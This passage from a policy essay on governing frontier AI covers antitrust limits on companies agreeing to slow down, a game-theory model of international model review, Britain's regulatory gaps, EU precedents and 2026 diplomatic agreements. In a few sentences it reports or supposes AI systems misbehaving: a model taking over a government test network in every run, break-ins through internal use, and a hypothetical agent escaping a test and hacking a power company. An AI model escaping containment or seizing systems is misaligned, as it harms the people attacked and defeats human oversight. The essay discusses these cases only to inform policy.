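An agreement among companies to slow down would let them be careful without losing customers, but competition law makes this risky. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with the essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs claim that this was part of an illegal deal that would make their subscriptions less valuable.

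American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down on its own or copying a rival's public decision. The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that an agreement existed, and a few approving social media posts may not be enough.

Companies accused of agreeing to limit competition couldn't count on safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

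Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Sam Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin the work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Lawfare, however, has argued that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages useful cooperation, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case.

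The debate over an antitrust waiver would be clearer if people distinguished sharing information from limiting output. When two companies warn each other about a jailbreak, both products become safer and the companies remain free to compete. An agreement not to release a better model until next year is much closer to what a cartel does, whatever the companies' reasons. Congress could protect safety warnings without permitting agreements to delay releases.

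A public rule avoids most of the legal problem. If a statute requires every frontier developer to complete the same tests, each company is obeying the law rather than making a deal with its rivals, and none loses customers to a competitor that skipped the tests. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. These are good reasons to prefer public oversight to private promises, and people who distrust the companies have another, since outsiders can read a statute and challenge it.

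But a law can restrict competition as effectively as a cartel. If the four defendants persuaded Congress to adopt their preferred limit on the pace of development, subscribers would still get slower improvements and could no longer sue over it. A requirement to pass a test is less likely to restrict competition than a fixed limit on progress, because a company that solves its safety problems early can still get ahead.

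### What a company's interest tells us

Almost everyone with money in AI would gain from the policy they recommend. This explains why companies make the arguments they do, but it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the British test network in every run, and that result would be the same if Anthropic and Microsoft had no commercial interests. Self-interest matters more when a company asks people to take its word for something, such as how dangerous an unreleased model is or how much a rule would cost.

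It is also a guide to which details to check:

| Who | What they want | How they could gain | A question to ask them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Mandatory tests at the frontier, with open weights left out | It sells computing to people who run open models | Should an open model as dangerous as a tested closed one stay exempt? |
| Anthropic | Tests for all sufficiently capable models, and limits on speed | It leads the field and sells closed models | Would it accept the same limits if a rival were ahead? |
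| Andreessen Horowitz | Light national rules instead of state laws | It invests in AI start-ups | Would it accept strict rules that applied only to the largest developers? |

A company's actions against its own commercial interests are better evidence of sincerity than its written statements. Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public is some evidence of sincerity, and so is Smith's suggestion on CNBC that by 2029 or 2030 some computing may belong in a national laboratory rather than at a company like his own. But sincere people can also write rules that happen to favor them. Officials should disclose whom they meet, give smaller developers the same chance to comment on drafts, and pay for enough in-house expertise that they don't have to rely on the companies they are testing.

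## Can one country's rules work when models are built elsewhere?

Anthropic and Microsoft addressed their proposals to Congress, which can regulate American developers directly. Most legislatures can't do that, because very few countries have a frontier developer. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that the most advanced models, open and closed, come mostly from firms based in the United States and China, and that those firms are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

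Models built in the United States or China can cause harm in other countries. A gang can rent an American model or download a Chinese one and use it to attack a hospital anywhere, and a pathogen made with a model's help could spread across borders. A government elsewhere can set conditions for selling a model in its territory and punish the criminals it catches, but it can't inspect a data centre in Texas or stop a company in Beijing from publishing its model's weights.

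A country that hosts developers may fear that careful review will let a rival overtake it, while a country without them may fear that developers will release models there late or not at all. Either fear can persuade a government to skip review, even if it thinks everyone would be safer if all countries reviewed models.

### A two-country game

Suppose two countries, each with its own developers, have to decide whether to review frontier models before release, and neither knows what the other will do. The payoffs are invented, and higher is better.

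| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips review** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by skipping whether B reviews (4 instead of 3) or skips (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both reviewed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to review don't help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

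This version treats an unreviewed model as a problem only for the country that loses the race. Now suppose that it endangers everyone, and subtract 2 from both countries wherever anyone skips:

| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A skips review** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If one country reviews, the other now does best by reviewing too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. If one skips, the other still does best by skipping, since it gets 0 rather than −1. Each country's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and the two can settle into both reviewing or both skipping.

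We can work out how much trust this takes. Let $c$ be the competitive advantage a country gives up by reviewing (1 in the tables), $s$ the shared danger (2 in the second table), and $q$ the chance that the other country reviews. Reviewing always costs $c$. It avoids the danger only if the other country reviews too. So reviewing pays if:

$$q \times s > c, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{c}{s}$$

With the figures above, a country should review if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the danger were 4 instead of 2, a 25% chance would be enough. Making review quicker would also lower the necessary chance. If the danger stayed at 2 but review lost a country only a quarter of a point, the necessary chance would fall to 12.5%.

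If A can check what B is doing, it needs to trust B even less. Suppose A has an 80% chance of catching B skipping, early enough to drop its own review and avoid falling behind. A then loses a point in only 20% of the cases where B skips, and reviewing is the better choice once $q$ is above about 17%.

However, verification gives a government that doubts the danger no reason to review its models. If its leaders think $s$ is below 1, they are still playing the first game, and skipping review looks best to them even if they are certain the other side will review. Research on how dangerous models are may therefore matter to diplomacy as much as inspectors do.

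The game leaves out a lot. Review can be partial, and a government learns useful things from testing its own companies' models even if no other government does the same. Countries also face the same choice with every new model, so one that skips review can expect others to skip it next time, which makes cooperation easier. But cooperation gets harder as more countries are involved. If three rivals are each 80% likely to review, and decide independently, the chance that all of them do is only 51%.

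It also leaves out countries like Britain, which depend mostly on other people's models.

### Britain's ten gaps

Britain has what Bloomberg describes as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, but no law on frontier AI. The committee's November report finds this unsatisfactory because the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and relies on voluntary arrangements. These don't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, that it will hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it thinks a model is unsafe and the company disagrees.

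The committee lists ten gaps. The table adds a rough assessment, not the committee's own, of how far Britain could fill each one alone.

| Gap | Could a British law fill it alone? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Yes |
| No legal power to get access to models | Only as a condition of doing business in Britain |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Only as a condition of doing business in Britain |
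| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | Only for work done in Britain |
| No required evidence of safety before release | For release in Britain |
| No mandatory incident reports | Largely, though officials would struggle to check on incidents abroad |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | For closed models, within Britain |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Barely, since anyone can download weights published abroad |
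| Inadequate liability and redress | Largely, though victims may struggle to collect from a foreign firm |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | For people who work in Britain |

Britain can do the most about gaps that concern its own market and courts. It has the least power over AI companies' internal use of their models, where the summer's break-ins happened, and over open weights, where mistakes last longest. It still has a little power over internal use because Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London.

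Other parts of the British state also want more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new AI law and a single regulator able to enforce it. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, thought no country's approach to AI was "fit for purpose". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the day should mark the start of "a new conversation about AI". According to a transcript published by the chair of the business committee (Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he read from a letter the AI Security Institute had just sent him. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, then said that testing before release should become the norm.

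Jonathan Reynolds, Britain's business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that a law to slow or regulate frontier AI might mean that Britain "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, reports that he opposed legally requiring independent tests before release and thought no single country could pass such a law. He also argued that having rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

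The committee's report proposes international cooperation alongside legislation. Reynolds's point about access still deserves a proper answer, because much of what the public knows about dangerous models comes from tests that companies allowed the institute to run.

### Would a British law cost access to new models?

Reynolds's argument is strongest when applied to the institute itself. A developer that trusts the testers may give them unusually deep access, as OpenAI has done. A law could require the same access, but a foreign company could comply grudgingly or delay its launch in Britain. It might also become more guarded if the testers' findings could lead to a fine. The Guardian reported that officials fear this and think the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

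But Britain has already lost some of that access without passing a law. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Anthropic appeared to have agreed. It made Claude Mythos 5.1 available only to a set of American organisations and did not give it to the institute.

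The administration said it wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official gave Politico a simpler reason: "Because they're American companies". Wanting to go first is understandable, and the delay need not be long. The British institute has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's cooperation. But the American testing centre has stopped publishing its model evaluations, so the public has to wait longer for test results whenever British testing is delayed.

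The episode weakens Reynolds's case, because staying on good terms with the companies didn't protect Britain from a decision made in Washington, but it doesn't show that a law would have worked better. If Parliament had required Anthropic to submit Mythos 5.1 before selling it in Britain, Anthropic could have obeyed both governments by continuing not to sell it there.

Reynolds's own government also seems less sure than he is that one country can't act. In October it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes this as very broad discretion to inspect the companies and test their platforms. The clause is compatible with Reynolds's view if ministers want a power to use in particular cases rather than a duty to test every model.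 Even so, companies that don't want British inspections would have reason to worry about it.

### What happened when Europe set rules

The EU offers the best test of how companies respond to foreign regulation. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies often adopt European rules worldwide. They do so when the European market is too large to abandon and making one product costs less than making two. Frontier models fit this pattern fairly well, since developers don't want to train a separate one for Europe.

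Companies have nonetheless launched several AI products late in the EU:

| Product | What happened in Europe | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI made changes | Privacy |
| Google's Bard | Arrived in July 2023, almost four months after Britain | Privacy |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after its American launch | Competition |
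| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Meta excluded EU-based developers from the licence | Unpredictable regulation, according to Meta |
| GPT-5 | Arrived in August 2025 at the same time as elsewhere | None |

When companies have delayed products in Europe, the products have usually arrived after weeks or months. The delays were mostly due to privacy and competition law, which required companies to change what a product did or how they used people's data. GPT-5 is the most relevant case, because OpenAI launched it five days after the AI Act's duties for such models took effect. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice.

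Italy's privacy regulator got OpenAI to make changes within a month, which is some evidence against the claim that no country can act alone. But the regulator was applying a law that the whole EU shares.

Britain, with about 69 million people, has less leverage than the EU, with 450 million. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. So companies sometimes withdraw a feature from Britain when they dislike a demand. But Apple kept selling iPhones there, and the order would have made its product less secure, whereas testing an AI model doesn't require the company to weaken it.

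The committee itself cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output. If all of that depended on having the newest model, a two-month delay would cost at most about £6 billion. The real cost would be far smaller, since British firms could keep using the previous model. Permanently losing all access would do more harm, but no developer has cut off the EU that way.

The law's design would therefore matter a great deal. If Britain asked for roughly what developers already give the European Commission, they would have little reason to stay away, because the work would be done. A test unique to Britain that delayed every launch would be much riskier. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. That seems right, provided the terms are easy for companies to meet.

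### Would oversight hand the lead to China?

Reynolds also pointed out that much of the AI race is about competition between the US and China. American opponents of regulation argue more forcefully that if the US slows its companies down and China doesn't, the most powerful models will belong to an authoritarian state and nobody's safety rules will matter.

This argument is right only if review slows American developers by a lot compared with their lead. In early December the best Chinese open model was 93 days behind the best public American models in general ability, and Chinese models have been further behind in hacking. A 30-day delay to public release wouldn't slow American research if developers' own staff could keep using the model.

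The objection is stronger against checks on internal use. Four 30-day reviews a year would leave a developer's researchers without their newest model for 120 days. If each new model makes them 25% faster (an invented figure), they would get as much done in those 120 days as they could have done in 96 with the new model. They would lose 24 days a year, about a quarter of the lead. If each model doubled their speed, they would lose 60 days. So the more AI speeds up its own development, the more time a developer loses to each pause. The AI Security Institute and Amodei are worried about this same trend.

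Chinese developers need official acceptance before a public launch, yet they have stayed within a few months of the frontier. The argument that regulation would hand the lead to an unregulated rival therefore doesn't fit China. But the Chinese rules exempt internal use, so they provide no evidence about the effect of checks on internal use, which would slow research most.

China's statements are more cautious than its binding rules. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasted Xi's remark that AI must develop under human control with Trump's repeated dismissals of the idea that it could threaten humanity. The report by Qiao and colleagues, whose contributors include Chinese companies and state-linked institutes, calls for countries to coordinate both safety evaluations and the checking of safety commitments. Such statements don't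 guarantee action, however. China's government has ample power to stop a Beijing company from publishing dangerous weights, yet it let Moonshot publish a model that refused none of the British institute's hacking tasks.

A race can also be a reason for oversight. If a rival steals an American model, the United States immediately loses its lead, so rules that make developers protect their weights help preserve that lead. The administration accepted a version of this argument in June. Though it was among those most worried about the race, it evidently thought some delays were worthwhile, and it held back Anthropic's and OpenAI's models partly because it feared that China and Russia would use them.

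The China objection is therefore a weak argument against testing before public release and against security requirements. It is a strong argument against long pauses in internal use or limits on the pace of research that bind only one country. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, told the same BBC programme as Reynolds that AI training should pause. In the game, a pause has a very large $c$, so a government would need either to trust its rivals greatly or to have a very good way of checking on them.

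### What governments agreed in 2026

During Xi's state visit in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls it an AI dialogue. The difference is only in wording, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. In both versions, the purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

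Neither text defines an incident or sets a deadline for reporting one, and neither does *Urgent* (2026), the account from China's official news agency, Xinhua. The channel could still be useful. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for a US military attack, and a quick call could prevent a much worse crisis. But neither side can use a hotline to check whether the other is reviewing its models.

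Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this, so for now the only evidence for it is Bessent's statement.

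France has gathered a broader but less powerful group. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The Dutch government's website, Government.nl, lists the text as a diplomatic statement under the title *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration calls the risks and opportunities of frontier models "inherently global" and argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

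According to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, President Macron had named three priorities after talks in Paris with about 50 participants: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. The Paris Call is weaker on the first, promising outside testing only "where appropriate". Its signatories also promise shutdown mechanisms. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the Call too weak. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

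The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further on 23 November, calling for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Britain may try to supply part of that framework. Burnham intends to make AI central to its G20 presidency next year, and Byrne's committee is collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027.

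| Agreement or proposal | Who it covers | What it asks of them | How anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | The two governments | To exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | Each can see whether the other attends and answers |
| Shenzhen talks | The two governments | Unspecified "joint guardrails" | Trump gave no details that anyone could check |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts, shutdown mechanisms | Hard to do without deadlines or common limits |
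| Guterres's call | Nobody yet; addressed to all countries | A global framework by November 2027 | Independent oversight, still to be designed |
| British idea of a convention | Nobody yet | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

None of these lets one country find out whether another is reviewing its developers' models. They may slightly raise each government's estimate of $q$, since leaders who have publicly promised caution face some consequences for abandoning it. The promises also help establish that the danger is shared, which the second version of the game depends on. But they are no substitute for checking when countries distrust each other as much as the US and China do.

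### Shared tests, mutual recognition or a treaty body

The easiest next step is for countries to agree on how to test models. Each would keep its own laws and make its own decisions, but a result from London would mean the same thing in Washington or Beijing. Qiao and colleagues want evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The British and American institutes have already tested Kimi K3 together, and a network of government institutes has run joint exercises since 2024. Shared standards make review cheaper for companies, which lowers $c$. But they don't require anyone to test, and some tests of weapons-related abilities would have to remain secret even from allies.

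Mutual recognition goes further, because each country accepts the others' results instead of repeating the work. If ten countries each took 30 days to review a model, reviewing it one after another would take 300 days. Reviewing it at the same time would take 30 days but require ten teams of scarce experts. The US and the EU have relied on each other's inspections of most drug factories since 2019, so the method works when each side considers the other competent.

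Mutual recognition also depends on each side believing that the other's inspectors are independent. For decades Europe largely relied on American certification of Boeing's aircraft. After the two 737 MAX crashes, European regulators reviewed the redesigned plane themselves and cleared it about ten weeks after the Americans did. Britain would be in a similar position with frontier models. It could reasonably let the US test first if Washington shared the results promptly, but it would have to trust a testing centre whose senior staff are moving to the White House. Recognition between the US and China is much harder to imagine.

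Unlike either of these, a treaty body could check countries that don't trust each other. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for nuclear material. Inspectors could account for computer chips in a similar way, because the data centres that train frontier models are very large and use enormous amounts of electricity, which makes them hard to hide. But counting chips wouldn't show what a model can do or whether anyone tested it properly. To find that out, inspectors would need access to the models, which are among the most valuable secrets either country has.

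The nuclear comparison is also discouraging because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty fall mainly on countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the US and China, let the IAEA inspect only the civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI treaty would have to put most of its inspectors in those two countries.

| Option | What countries give up | What it does for trust |
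|---|---|---|
| Shared testing standards | Very little | Makes results comparable and review cheaper |
| Mutual recognition | The right to insist on their own tests | Makes review much cheaper among allies, but depends on trust they already have |
| A treaty body | Control over who sees their data centres and perhaps their models | Lets rivals check on each other |

Countries can combine more than one approach. Allies could start with shared standards and recognise each other's tests once they had compared enough results. The US and China could start with a narrower agreement, such as which incidents to report through their new channel and how quickly. A year may be long enough to negotiate that, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sends inspectors into other countries' factories, took more than a decade.
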